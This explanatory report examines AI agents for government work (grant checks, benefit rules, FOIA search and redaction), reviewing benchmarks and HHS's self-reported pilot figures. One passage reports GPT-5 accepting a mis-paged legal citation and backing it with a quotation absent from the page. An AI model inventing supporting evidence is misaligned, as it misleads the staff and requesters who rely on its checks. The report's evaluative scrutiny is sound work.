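Bid checks also have to be consistent. A losing bidder can challenge the award, and the agency may then have to show that it applied the same terms to everyone. If an agent reads "experience with similar projects" strictly for one company and generously for another, the agency would struggle to show that, even if each reading is defensible on its own. Staff can reduce the risk by agreeing on what such phrases mean before the agent reads any bids.

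For grant invoices, the main federal guidance is Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known as the Uniform Guidance. Some of its rules are simple. A grantee generally can't charge the government for alcohol, so an agent can flag wine on an itemised receipt. Other rules require a cost to be reasonable, meaning roughly that a prudent person would have paid it in the circumstances. An agent could compare the price with similar purchases, but a grants officer has to decide whether an urgent repair justified paying double.

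Even the arithmetic depends on choosing the right rule. For grantees that have not negotiated their own overhead rate, the 2024 revision of the guidance raised the standard rate from 10 per cent of certain direct costs to as much as 15 per cent. The revision took effect that October, and an older award may still carry the 10 per cent limit unless the agency amended it. Some spending, such as equipment, is excluded from the calculation. On an invoice with $70,000 of eligible direct costs and $30,000 of equipment, the grantee can claim $7,000 of overhead under the old rate or up to $10,500 under the new one. An agent that checked an award still under the old limit against the current guidance could approve a $3,500 overcharge without making an arithmetic error.

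Application papers seem simpler to check, because the agent mostly looks for blanks and differences. It might compare the name, birth date and address on a form with those on an identity card and a payslip. A scanning error can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7 and create a false mismatch. Names can also differ for ordinary reasons. María López García may appear as María López on one paper and María García on another.

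The agency has to decide what happens after the agent flags a difference. If an employee compares the two papers first, a misread digit wastes only a minute. If the software automatically writes to the applicant, the same error could delay a benefit for an eligible person, who has to prove her date of birth. If the agent misses a difference, the agency could pay the wrong person. An agency that measured only how many mismatches the agent caught would overlook the applicants it delayed by mistake.

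### Policy questions

Google also presents the product as a research assistant. A caseworker could ask whether someone is eligible for a benefit, and the agent would answer from the Code of Federal Regulations (federal agencies' standing rules), the Federal Register (the government's daily publication of new and proposed rules), state codes, and the agency's internal manuals. The answer would cite the page and paragraph.

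The caseworker can quickly confirm that the cited paragraph contains the rule the agent described. Confirming that the rule governs the case is harder. A statute overrides a regulation that conflicts with it, and a regulation overrides a manual. But manuals tend to use the same everyday terms as the staff who search them, so a search may well rank the manual first.

SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, generally limits adults without dependants to three months of benefits in three years unless they work or train for enough hours. In July 2025, Congress raised the upper age for this limit from 54 to 64. For some time afterwards, the Code of Federal Regulations still had the lower age, as would any manual based on it. An agent relying on these sources could have told a caseworker clearly, with an accurate citation, that the limit did not apply to a 58-year-old. To answer correctly,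 it would have needed the new statute, and acts of Congress are in neither the Code of Federal Regulations nor the Federal Register.

An agent that relies on the Federal Register can make the opposite mistake and apply a rule too early. The Register publishes proposed rules as well as final ones, and a final rule may not take effect for months. A court can also block a rule whose text remains in the published code. An agent should report a rule's status and effective date along with its wording, and staff should ask for both if it doesn't.

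Some eligibility questions remain difficult even when the agent has found the right text. Federal rules exempt people who are unfit for work from the SNAP time limit. The 58-year-old's age is on record, but whether a bad back makes her unfit for work may depend on a medical certificate, an interview and a caseworker's assessment.

The agent can also turn a decision into a plain-language notice. This could be one of its more useful functions, because long official letters often confuse recipients. An employee can check the dates, amounts and appeal deadline against the original, but only someone who knows the programme would notice if the notice changed "you may" to "you must".

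## Controlled tests of AI search, citation and redaction

Researchers have run controlled experiments on the techniques that Gemini for government services relies on, but only with other products or standalone AI models. Several of these experiments included Google's models, though none as new as Gemini 4 Argon.

### Recall and precision

Suppose 200 of an agency's 10,000 documents are relevant to a request. A search system returns 250 documents, of which 180 are relevant. Its recall, the share of relevant documents that it returned, is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Its precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, is 180 out of 250, or 72%.

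Missing 20 relevant documents harms the requester, who may never learn that they exist. Staff also have to spend time reading the 70 irrelevant documents and setting them aside. A system can raise its recall by returning more documents, but one that returned all 10,000 would have perfect recall and be useless. Researchers therefore report both precision and recall, or combine them in a score called F1, which is high only when both are high. In this example, F1 is 80%.

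Two other measures can make a system look better than it is when relevant documents are rare. Accuracy is the share of all documents that the system sorts correctly. A system that returned nothing would sort 9,800 of the 10,000 correctly and score 98%. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Here it is 20 out of 9,750, or 0.2%, which sounds negligible even though the system missed a tenth of the relevant documents.

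In redaction, low recall can expose someone's home address. If precision is low and the reviewer accepts a wrong flag, the agency unlawfully withholds information from the requester.

### Sorting a whole collection

Lawyers have long used machine learning to sort documents for lawsuits. Reviewers label some documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from those labels to rank or sort the rest. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that results in 2009 tests on 569,034 emails ranged from 87% recall with 67% precision to 69% recall with 88% precision.

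In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of this approach with generative AI. *Results Are In*, a summary by Keeling, one of the firm's partners, appeared on the blog of Relativity, which makes the software he tested. Both methods sorted about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it concerned compliance with federal rules about drug marketing and controlled substances.

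In the first method, a lawyer wrote instructions and a language model labelled every document. In the second method, a team of 24 people read documents chosen by older machine-learning software. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers, and judged 73 of them relevant.

The language model found 64 of the 73 relevant documents in the sample, a recall of 88%, and the team found 47, or 64%. The model was less precise. Of the 224 documents it flagged, 29% were relevant, compared with 39% of the 120 the team flagged. The AI method took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while the team worked for 1,123 hours.

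Cormack and Grossman, who helped to develop the older kind of software, reanalysed the data and argued that the comparison was unfair. The team's lawyers could reject documents that their software had picked out, but nobody filtered the language model's choices. When they gave both tools the same treatment, the AI's advantage disappeared:

| Comparison | Recall with generative AI | Recall with older software |
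|---|---|---|
| As Redgrave reported it: AI alone against software plus lawyers | 88% | 64% |
| Lawyers make the final decision for both | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software makes the final decision for both | 88% | 97% |

The lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so better software could hardly have raised their recall. The 97% also needs some caution, because the older software had put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, more than three-quarters of the collection, and few clients would pay for lawyers to read that many. Cormack and Grossman also tested a cheaper version of the older approach, trained on the lawyers' labels for just 2,000 documents. It roughly matched the language model and ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation.

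A FOIA office would save less labour than a law firm. If the sample was typical, the language model flagged about 10,000 documents in the whole collection and the team flagged about 5,400. FOIA staff have to check every page for exemptions before release, so they would still have to read most of what the AI flagged, or at least enough of each document to discard it.

The study also showed how much recall depends on who judges relevance. Of the documents that either the expert or the team considered relevant, they agreed on only 32%. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 16% to 35%. Any recall figure therefore partly reflects whether two people understood a request in the same way. Reviewers would probably disagree more about a vague FOIA request.

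In *Gen AI TAR*, the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron pointed out that the team's quality check had failed. The team sampled the documents it had set aside, as is standard, and estimated its recall at 100% when the true figure was 64%. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a relevant document, the mistake became a training example for the software, and the check could not detect it. An agency that samples its discarded documents should include those rejected by people as well as by software, and ask someone new to read them.

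### Searching by query

In all of these tests, the software could read every document. That setup resembles one in which an agency has copied its records into Google's index, but even then the agent reads only the passages that a search returns. With a live connection, the agent also depends on another company's search engine. Tests in which the AI has to write its own searches are therefore a better guide to the product, and their results are worse.

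In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025), Choubey, Peng and colleagues at the software firm Salesforce simulated a company's records. They generated 39,190 items, including documents, meeting transcripts and chat messages, and wrote questions that required evidence from several of them. The best agents averaged about 33 out of 100, mainly because they failed to find all the evidence and then reasoned from what they had. The records were artificial, but failing to find all the relevant material is also the main risk in a records request.

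Newer Gemini models are better at answering questions that require web search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a set of benchmarks that Google maintains. One of these, FACTS Search, has 1,884 questions, most of which require several steps of web searching, and every model uses the same search engine. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64% correctly, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 84%. Google DeepMind (2025) described this as a 55% cut in the error rate.

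These questions each have a single answer, though, such as a person's birthplace, so an agent can stop searching once it finds it, whereas a records request has no such stopping point. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question, which would be very few for a request covering two years of correspondence across several offices. It declined to answer only 4% of the questions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although the two were about equally accurate when they did answer. A FOIA officer might prefer the model that declines more often, because a reply that nothing was found at least prompts another search.

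Systematic reviews are closer to records requests, because reviewers try to find every study on a question. Librarians usually write the database queries. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) found that recall averaged about 15% lower with AI-written queries than with manual ones. An earlier study had found gaps of 35% and 60% on the same two collections, so the models or the methods had improved. The AI's queries tended to be more precise, but a records requester needs high recall more than precision. An agent can partly make up for narrow queries by trying many of them, if it is instructed to keep going.

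### How a real citation can fail

*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, tests separately for three kinds of citation error: the source does not exist, the answer misdescribes it, or the source is real and correctly described but does not support the claim it is cited for.

For example, section 12 of an agency's travel manual might let staff exceed the hotel limit if a supervisor approves in advance. An answer that cites section 47 fails the first test if the manual ends at section 30. An answer that cites section 12 but leaves out the supervisor's approval fails the second. An answer that cites section 12 to show that staff may exceed the meal limit fails the third, because the section covers hotels, not meals. Software can catch the first error by looking up the section number, but a person has to read the section to catch the other two.

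These errors were common in early commercial products. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieved documents before answering. Some suppliers of such tools had advertised them as free of hallucinations. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. These figures do not predict how a 2026 product will perform, but they showed that retrieval alone did not solve the problem.

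### Tests of grounded answers

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a Google benchmark, revised later that year, that measures whether a model's answers are supported by a document it is given. Each task gives the model a document of up to roughly 25,000 words, a request, such as for a summary or an explanation, and an instruction to use only the document. Two other AI models judge the response, which fails if any factual claim lacks support in the document or if it avoids the request by being too vague.

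Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 74% of the time, the highest score that Cheng and colleagues reported. The newer Gemini 3 Pro passed 69%, although it scored higher than 2.5 Pro on the four FACTS benchmarks combined. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 70%, and its successor GPT-5.1 passed only 50%. An agency therefore can't assume that a newer model will stick more closely to the agency's documents. One unsupported sentence is enough to fail a long answer, so these scores don't mean that a quarter of the sentences were false.

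The judges made many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and the two judges agreed with people on 76% and 72%. People had rated 79% of the responses as grounded, so a judge that passed every response would have agreed with them more often, but it would have caught no errors. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an agency's answers would be wrong.

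The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes policy research difficult. The model receives the right document instead of having to find it, and the researchers avoided questions that needed expert knowledge or logical reasoning. A model could pass every task and still give a caseworker the wrong age limit for food assistance if it worked from an outdated document.

*GRACE* (2026) tested AI models' answers about Canadian law, including which sections of statutes they cited. A small model trained for the task cited 78% of the sections in the reference answers when it was given the text of the law, and 17% without it. A model of the same size without that training cited 58% with the text and 10% without it. Much larger models would probably do better, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the scores. Even with the text, the trained model left out about one section in five,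 and in regulations a missing section may well contain the exception to a rule.

Accuracy and citation quality also need separate scores. *L-MARS* (2025) tested AI systems on bar exam questions and on 50 legal questions whose answers change over time. On the bar exam questions, accuracy was roughly the same across retrieval methods, even where the evidence behind an answer was faulty. A caseworker may not notice when a correct answer has the wrong citation, but the agency will when an applicant appeals and it has to justify the decision.

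### Checking citations with a second model

If models make citation errors, an agency might use another model to check each citation before staff see it. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested this approach on about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Verma left some intact and corrupted others by substituting a different case or changing only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then read each claim with the cited text and judged whether the text supported it.

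The models tested caught at least 93% of the citations to a wrong case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the test, caught 56% of these page errors in opinions and 83% in briefs. It also rejected about one in nine valid citations.

In one example, a court opinion quoted the phrase "statements must be analyzed in context" from an earlier ruling. Verma changed the page number so that the citation led to a passage about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its decision with a quotation that was not on the page. It did something similar in about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that it missed. It seems to have accepted the casino passage because it came from the right case and the right dispute.

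An ordinary text search, without AI, would catch many of these mistakes. When GPT-5 missed an error in a claim that contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. Verma also tried stricter instructions, telling the models to check that any quoted words appeared in the cited text and that the text supported the specific claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro then caught 68% of all wrong-page errors in court opinions, up from 56%, while its false alarms rose from 11% to 14%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarms tripled to 36%, enough for staff to start ignoring them.

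The test covered only case law. It is harder than an agency's usual work in one respect, because legal arguments often rely on analogy, while a regulation generally states its rule more directly. But an agency's manual has many neighbouring pages on the same subject, and mistaking one for another is the kind of error the models missed.

A correct citation may reveal little about how the model reached its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of models' reasoning on court decisions and contracts, warned against treating citations as sufficient evidence of that. This matters more when an agent cites an exemption to justify a redaction than when it answers a policy question. Staff can read the cited rule and judge a policy answer themselves, but the model may have flagged a passage for redaction for some other reason and added the exemption afterwards.

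### Redacting personal data

Software finds personal information more reliably than it determines whether that information should be removed. The security company A10 Networks tested both tasks in 2026. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents marked up by hand, including government forms. It separated information that should always be removed from information whose removal depends on the context. For example, a phone number that is harmless in a public directory may be harmful in a medical record.

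The redaction score, which has a maximum of 1, rises when a model covers the mandatory items and falls when it blacks out safe text. The best general-purpose models, equipped with software tools, averaged 0.71, while the best smaller specialised models reached 0.58. On a subset of 48 documents that 85 people also redacted, the leading models scored 0.81 and the people 0.77. So current models can match ordinary people at this task, although the participants were not FOIA officers and no document was longer than ten pages.

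The participants agreed with the researchers on 89% of the mandatory redactions and 94% of the safe text, but on only 48% of the items that depended on context. Those items may have no correct answer for a model to match. An agency that wants consistent redactions has to write down its own rules, such as when to release junior staff's work phone numbers, before it can measure how well an AI agent follows them.

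Removing a name also doesn't always stop readers from inferring a sensitive fact. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested this with 514 texts, 136 of them emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could learn or infer from the texts and gave AI models security policies that made some of them sensitive. Masking words and phrases removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model that did the masking. Another AI model could still infer the rest.

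Rewriting the text removed more than masking did. GPT-5 mini scored highest, removing 81% of the sensitive facts after two rounds but keeping only 38% of the harmless ones. Rewriting is of little use for FOIA, though, because an agency has to release the record with passages removed, not a paraphrase. The masking method in this test relied mainly on keywords, so a well-instructed agent might do better. But if an agency redacts a complainant's name and leaves in her job title, the date and the office, her colleagues will still know who she is.

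### Redacting internal deliberation

The exemption for internal deliberation is harder. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2020) built a public collection for testing it from the files of Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, two White House advisers under President Bill Clinton. Lawyers with FOIA expertise labelled about 2,700 paragraphs as deliberative or not, and the researchers trained several kinds of software on the labels.

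When the software was trained and tested on the same adviser's papers, with labels from the same reviewer, the best F1 scores were between 70% and 83%. When it was trained on one adviser's papers and tested on the other's, the best scores fell to 57% and 54%. Flagging every paragraph would have scored 39% and 49% on those papers. Searching for words such as "recommendation" and "candid" did worse than the trained software in almost every test, and typically found about a third of the exempt paragraphs. An agency that trained such a tool on one office's files would need to test it again before using it for another office.

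Two of the lawyers separately labelled 447 paragraphs and disagreed on 75, about one in six. Many of the disagreements were over talking points that staff had written for officials' public appearances. Federal judges have also disagreed about whether the privilege covers these. After discussion the two lawyers agreed on every paragraph, but no software could have scored 100% against both lawyers' first answers.

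Language models don't need training on each office's files. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested two of them on 4,502 sentences from the same White House papers, 1,291 of which other researchers had labelled as deliberative. They compared the results with those of BERT, an older language model that the other researchers had trained on labelled sentences:

| System | Recall | Precision |
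|---|---|---|
| BERT, with training | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that can run on an office computer, with its best prompt | 80% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a one-sentence prompt | 81% | 55% |

The test in the last row is the closest to Google's redaction agent, though a 2026 agent would run a newer model with much longer instructions. Gemini found about 1,040 deliberative sentences and missed about 250. It also wrongly flagged about 840 others, roughly a quarter of the sentences an agency could have released.

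Larooij and Graus consider recall more important, because failing to redact something sensitive can do more harm than suggesting too many redactions. That is reasonable if a reviewer removes the mistaken flags, but if the reviewer accepts them, the requester loses a quarter of the releasable text, and BERT's results would have served them better. BERT's figures may be too favourable, however, because its training data included papers from the same advisers.

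More elaborate methods did not help Gemini much. Its recall was no higher with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning than with the simple prompt. When the researchers had a second copy of the model check the first copy's work, and a third settle disagreements, recall fell by two percentage points and precision rose by one. Agencies should therefore ask for evidence before they pay for several agents to check one another's redactions.

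The labels covered only sentences that were deliberative regardless of context, and the models classified each sentence without its surrounding text. "I'd close the lower loop until August", from the invented campground email, would probably be labeled deliberative, because it has the features that the researchers found in the deliberative sentences that were easiest to classify, 85% of which had a first-person word such as "I" or "we". But whether the agency could withhold it depended on what the manager wrote six days later. Neither this test nor the 2020 one covered whether release would cause foreseeable harm, so neither measured the complete legal decision.

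### From the laboratory to an agency's archive

The test documents were cleaner than many agency files. Most of RedactionBench's documents began as PDFs, and Brynjólfsson and colleagues repaired the extracted text, including broken tables, before testing the models, whereas an agency's agent would have to work with the broken tables. Baron and colleagues selected files that contained plenty of deliberative material. When they added documents that any FOIA lawyer would rule out immediately, such as newspaper articles, one of their scores fell from 70% to 67%. The software processed paragraphs in isolation, so it couldn't identify which ones came from a newspaper.

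The opioid papers, the Clinton files and the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, which make up most of RedacBench, are also famous and have been online for years. The models may therefore have been trained on them or on articles about them, but they won't have been trained on routine records such as a county's correspondence with a paving contractor.

Leftover markings can make a test easier than the real task. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes this problem in US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published. Many cables still contained classification codes, so software could score well by learning to spot them. Officials sometimes type "pre-decisional" at the top of a document out of habit, and software that relied on such labels would repeat the officials' mistakes.

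Researchers also tend to test one stage at a time, but a request passes through several. If a search finds 80% of the relevant text and the redaction stage wrongly removes 10% of what should be released, the requester receives 72%. *DRBench* (2025) comes closer to testing the whole process, with 100 research tasks that include policy analysis and compliance checks. Agents have to combine public web pages with a company's emails, slides, chats and spreadsheets, but they produce a research report rather than a set of records for release.

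An agency would struggle to measure recall on its own files because nobody knows how many relevant records exist. For a typical topic in the 2009 email tests, a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about six relevant ones. If the AI agent had found five of those six, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

A cheaper check would be to rerun requests that the agency has already closed, using agents that have no access to the old response files. Staff could compare the two sets of records and examine every difference. Redgrave's reviewers missed a third of the relevant documents, so the old response isn't a perfect answer key. Some records that look like the agent's mistakes might be ones the agency should have found the first time.

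## What agencies report from using AI on public records

An agency in the preview could already check Gemini for government services by rerunning its closed requests. Google has named two agencies, the State of Missouri and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but neither has published results from such a check or any other measurement of the product. The only evidence so far is a general remark from a Missouri official and striking figures from HHS about a system that Google probably did not make.

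### The two named testers

Both agencies had been testing the product for several weeks when Google announced it on 20 October, according to EconoTimes's summary of a Nextgov/FCW report. By early December they had probably had it for about three months at most. That is long enough to count how often staff reject the agent's suggestions, but too short to show much about backlogs, because a large request can easily stay open longer.

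Tim Marczewski, director of AI and innovation at Missouri's Office of Administration, said that automating routine work was helping the state deliver services faster. He didn't say how much faster or which services he meant. Google's launch examples included comparing wage statements, leases and payslips for mismatched details, so the routine work could be checking benefit applications. Nothing published shows that Missouri has used the product on a public records request under its Sunshine Law.

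Even less is known about HHS's test. Google billed the product as already in use there, as Will reported, without identifying the office or the task. HHS is a huge department with nine FOIA centres, and it was already trying several other AI tools. In its 2026 report on how it handles FOIA, HHS described these among others:

- The Office of the Secretary was piloting a system that judges whether records fall within a request and which exemptions apply.
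- The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) was building its own redaction tool for three exemptions that often apply to its records, covering commercial information, personal privacy, and privacy in law-enforcement files. It also used search software from Microsoft and Relativity to find emails and remove duplicates.
- The National Institutes of Health had licensed software that tracks a face through a video and redacts it for the whole recording.

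A claim that AI has sped up FOIA work at HHS is therefore unclear unless it names the tool. The report form asked the department to estimate, if possible, how much time and money such technology had saved. HHS described the tools but gave no estimate.

### The pilot's figures

HHS published figures in the overview of its FOIA pilot in November 2026. That month it also opened Radical Transparency, a website that puts tens of thousands of government records in one searchable place, according to an HHS press release (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* that the department wanted a more efficient and responsive FOIA programme.

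A year and a half earlier, in April 2025, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had pledged to create a website for HHS documents and restore the production of records, which staff cuts had reportedly slowed, according to a news story reposted by Blutstein (2025) in *FOIA News*. HHS wanted to release more records after losing some of the staff who prepared them, so it had an obvious use for software that could do the first round of redaction.

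The overview from HHS covers four pieces of work:

| Material | Processing time | What HHS reported about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,102 documents (13,089 pages), with 148,813 redactions | 8 hours 4 minutes | No name, personal address or identifying number left unredacted in the pages people checked |
| 13,456 documents (44,811 pages) | 19 hours 16 minutes | "Maximum accuracy", with no figure |
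| A spreadsheet of 17,457 cells | 2 minutes 29 seconds | Nothing |
| 231,457 cells | "A few days" | Nothing |

HHS also wrote that records submitted for its review had so far met "the highest accuracy standard (<5% error rate)". It did not attribute that rate to any one of the four.

The software processed about 1,600 pages an hour in the first test and 2,300 in the second, which is believable because a language model can read many documents at once. These speeds don't include human review, and HHS says its analysts review and approve every suggestion. At one minute a page, reviewing all 13,089 pages would take one analyst 218 hours, or more than five working weeks.

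The pilot could still save a lot of labour, because without the software staff would have to do the first round too. To measure the saving, HHS would have to compare total staff hours for similar records with and without the software. It estimated the manual alternative only as "voluminous reviewer-days", without giving a number.

The software's speed on the smaller spreadsheet job was a poor guide to its speed on the larger one. At the smaller job's rate, it would have finished the larger job's 231,457 cells in about 33 minutes, but it took a few days. Some cells held narratives of more than 1,100 words, which probably explains part of the difference. An agency planning to use such software should time it on its own records, including the difficult ones.

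### Who supplied the system

No published source attributes the pilot to Google. HHS did not name a supplier in the overview, but its earlier paperwork suggests the supplier was a small company called Anata.

On 23 September 2025, HHS (2025) posted a notice that it intended to hire Anata, without competition, for a pilot of an AI redaction tool for FOIA. HigherGov's *FOIA Backlog Reduction Pilot* (2025) records the resulting contract of about $3.7 million, which ran from 29 September 2025 to 29 April 2026. The government described the purchase as an "AI/LLM-based automated review and redaction system". In its FOIA report, HHS used almost the same words for the pilot in the Office of the Secretary.

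HHS (2026) approved a privacy assessment covering Anata's redaction suite on 2 July 2026, when the suite was in its test phase and supporting the department's FOIA office. The suite runs entirely in HHS's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

So Anata very likely supplied the redaction part of the pilot. Some doubt remains because the contract as first recorded ended seven months before HHS published its figures, and the privacy assessment was written before the figures came out. It is less clear who supplied the search part. In the July assessment, the only AI use was suggesting redactions and exemptions. In November, HHS wrote that it had just connected the pilot to its record systems so that FOIA staff could search them directly. The search software could have come from Anata or another supplier. HHS was testing Google's product at about the same time, but the timing is not evidence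 that Google supplied the software.

The 2025 notice describes Anata's engine, which HHS calls "Super Intelligence", as built on large language models, the same broad kind of AI as Gemini. The pilot also divides the work much as Google's records agents do. Its results are therefore useful evidence of what this kind of software can do, but they don't measure the accuracy of Google's version. HHS wrote that Anata had trained its technology on HHS-specific records, so the tool might do worse at another agency, and a general agent working from written instructions might do worse on HHS's files.

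The notice also shows that HHS did little testing before the purchase. HHS acknowledged that no similar federal agency had successfully deployed the system, and relied instead on private-sector use and demonstrations. It wrote that competing products could not meet its accuracy thresholds, but did not say what those thresholds were. It cited the urgency of its backlog and the lawsuits it faced as reasons for skipping even a limited competition. The contract's start date was one day before the deadline for other companies to respond to the notice.

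The November figures may still be right, but they come from a department that chose the tool without competition, needed it to work, and then evaluated it itself. An outside audit, or even just a published method, would make them much more convincing.

### What a 5% error rate could mean

HHS did not say what the 5% counts. The possible units give very different results, as the first test shows:

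| If the rate counts | Total in the first test | Errors allowed at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,102 | About 55 |
| Pages | 13,089 | About 654 |
| Redactions | 148,813 | About 7,440 |

These are upper limits because HHS put the rate below 5%, so the true number of errors could be far smaller. But a reader can't tell which row applies.

The same percentage is also a much better result if it is measured by page than by redaction. The software averaged about 11 redactions a page. If 5% of them were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 44% of the pages would contain at least one error. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when the software misreads one form throughout a file, so the share of pages would probably be lower, but it could still be many times 5%.

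Counting errors per redaction also leaves out text the software should have redacted but missed. If a patient's address stayed visible, it wouldn't be among the 148,813 redactions, so checking them wouldn't find it. The errors that are counted may differ greatly in severity. Exposing a Social Security number can harm someone permanently, whereas a wrong exemption label on a properly withheld number is usually easy to correct.

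The 5% may not measure the AI's own work. HHS applied the rate to "records submitted for HHS review", which suggests that someone prepared them first. The privacy assessment describes legal reviewers who accept, edit and add redactions in Anata's system before the records go to HHS, and it mentions that Anata's contractors also have review responsibilities. If the pilot worked this way, HHS was checking records that people had already corrected.

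A combined error rate for the AI and its reviewers would still be useful, because requesters receive the finished records rather than the software's first attempt. But it would be weak evidence of the AI's own accuracy, and any calculation of the savings would need to include the reviewers' hours. HHS could settle the question by saying at which stage it counted the errors.

### What the checked pages show

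HHS's most reassuring result is that no name, personal address or identifying number remained in the pages that people reviewed. HHS did not say how many pages they reviewed, and the result would be less reassuring if there were only a few.

If reviewers had checked 300 randomly chosen pages and found no missed items, about 1% of all pages could still contain one. At that rate, about one in twenty samples of 300 would have no missed items. Across 13,089 pages, 1% is about 131 pages with a name or number exposed. If reviewers had checked only 30 pages and found none, the true rate could be nearly 10%, or roughly 1,250 pages. These calculations would not be valid if reviewers had picked the pages for convenience rather than at random.

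These exposures could be serious. In its privacy assessment, HHS estimated that Anata's system would hold personal information about at least a million people, including medical records and passport numbers.

The result also covers only the kind of information that software finds most easily. HHS wants the pilot to protect trade secrets and other exempt material too, but it published no separate result for those.

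A check that finds no missed names also doesn't show that the software left the right text visible. A program that blacked out every word would pass the same check. HHS presumably meant names it was entitled to withhold when it reported "not a single name" left unredacted. Redacting every name would be a fault, because agencies ordinarily release the names of senior officials and often need to release the names of companies. HHS published no figure for text that the software withheld wrongly.

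HHS could probably produce one without much trouble. According to the privacy assessment, Anata's suite logs the AI's recommendations and what reviewers do with them. The logs may include the exact redacted text, which the suite keeps for 18 months. HHS could count how often reviewers removed a suggested redaction and how often they added one. It has also approved the use of personal information in these records for testing the accuracy of AI redaction, so privacy rules shouldn't prevent this.

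The logs would not show a wrong suggestion as an error if a reviewer had accepted it. A better check would be to have a FOIA officer who had not seen the AI's reasons review a random sample of 500 of the 148,813 redactions. At two minutes each, this would take less than 17 hours. If the officer found 25 of them wrong, HHS could estimate that about 5,000 to 11,000 of all the redactions were wrong. Finding information that the AI had missed would take a separate sample of whole pages, because the first sample would contain only redactions.

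### Other federal agencies

HHS is far from alone in trying AI on records requests. In late September 2026 The Washington Post published an investigation into the tools that federal agencies were adopting for this work. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, summarised what it found about four of them:

| Agency | Tool or supplier | Status |
|---|---|---|
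| Customs and Border Protection | An AI tool from Google | Acquiring it |
| Interior Department | Microsoft | Using it |
| Justice Department | Veritone, an AI company | Using it |
| HHS | A tool called FRED, with an unnamed contractor | Developing it |

Customs and Border Protection has the closest connection to Google. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which receives more records requests than any other federal department, so a tool that worked well there could affect many people. But the Post's investigation appeared almost a month before Google launched Gemini for government services, and the agency may have been buying part of the older Gemini for Government package or a different product. It had no results to report because it was still acquiring the tool.

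FRED may be another name for the pilot that HHS described in November. If so, the unnamed contractor is probably Anata. But the name FRED doesn't appear in HHS's overview or in its paperwork for Anata's system, and a department with nine FOIA centres could easily have two such projects.

The Justice Department's choice of Veritone may influence other agencies, because its Office of Information Policy advises them on FOIA. If the department published a good test of its Veritone tools, agencies considering Google's product could test it the same way.

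The federal government says AI will "significantly reduce" processing times. Employees still review the AI's recommendations, according to the investigation, and agencies will gradually use it more. The time savings are therefore mostly a forecast. In Yildirim's summary, none of the four agencies gave an error rate or compared its processing times before and after adopting a tool.

### Whether AI will increase withholding

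David Cuillier, who directs the Brechner Freedom of Information Project at the University of Florida, told the Post that AI could give the federal government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". He also said, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency*, that getting information from the government becomes harder every year.

Critics can object to AI redaction even if the software judges each passage as well as a person does, because it makes redaction almost effortless. When people redact by hand, each redaction takes a little effort, and a tired reviewer may leave a harmless sentence alone. The software in HHS's pilot made nearly 149,000 redactions in about the length of a working day, and someone has to spend time removing each one that shouldn't be there. An agency that already preferred to withhold information could withhold much more without anyone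 deciding to become more secretive.

Some evidence supports this worry. In the laboratory test described earlier, one Gemini model wrongly flagged about a quarter of the releasable sentences in White House papers. The accuracy result HHS highlighted counts only information that the software failed to hide, so heavier redaction could only improve it.

Heavy redaction doesn't guarantee privacy. Yildirim pointed to the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Representative Jamie Raskin complained that they had "tons of completely unnecessary redactions", yet they also exposed information about victims. Congress had ordered that release under a separate law, and Yildirim did not attribute the mistakes to AI. But the release shows that an agency can withhold too much and too little in the same set of records, so it has to measure both.

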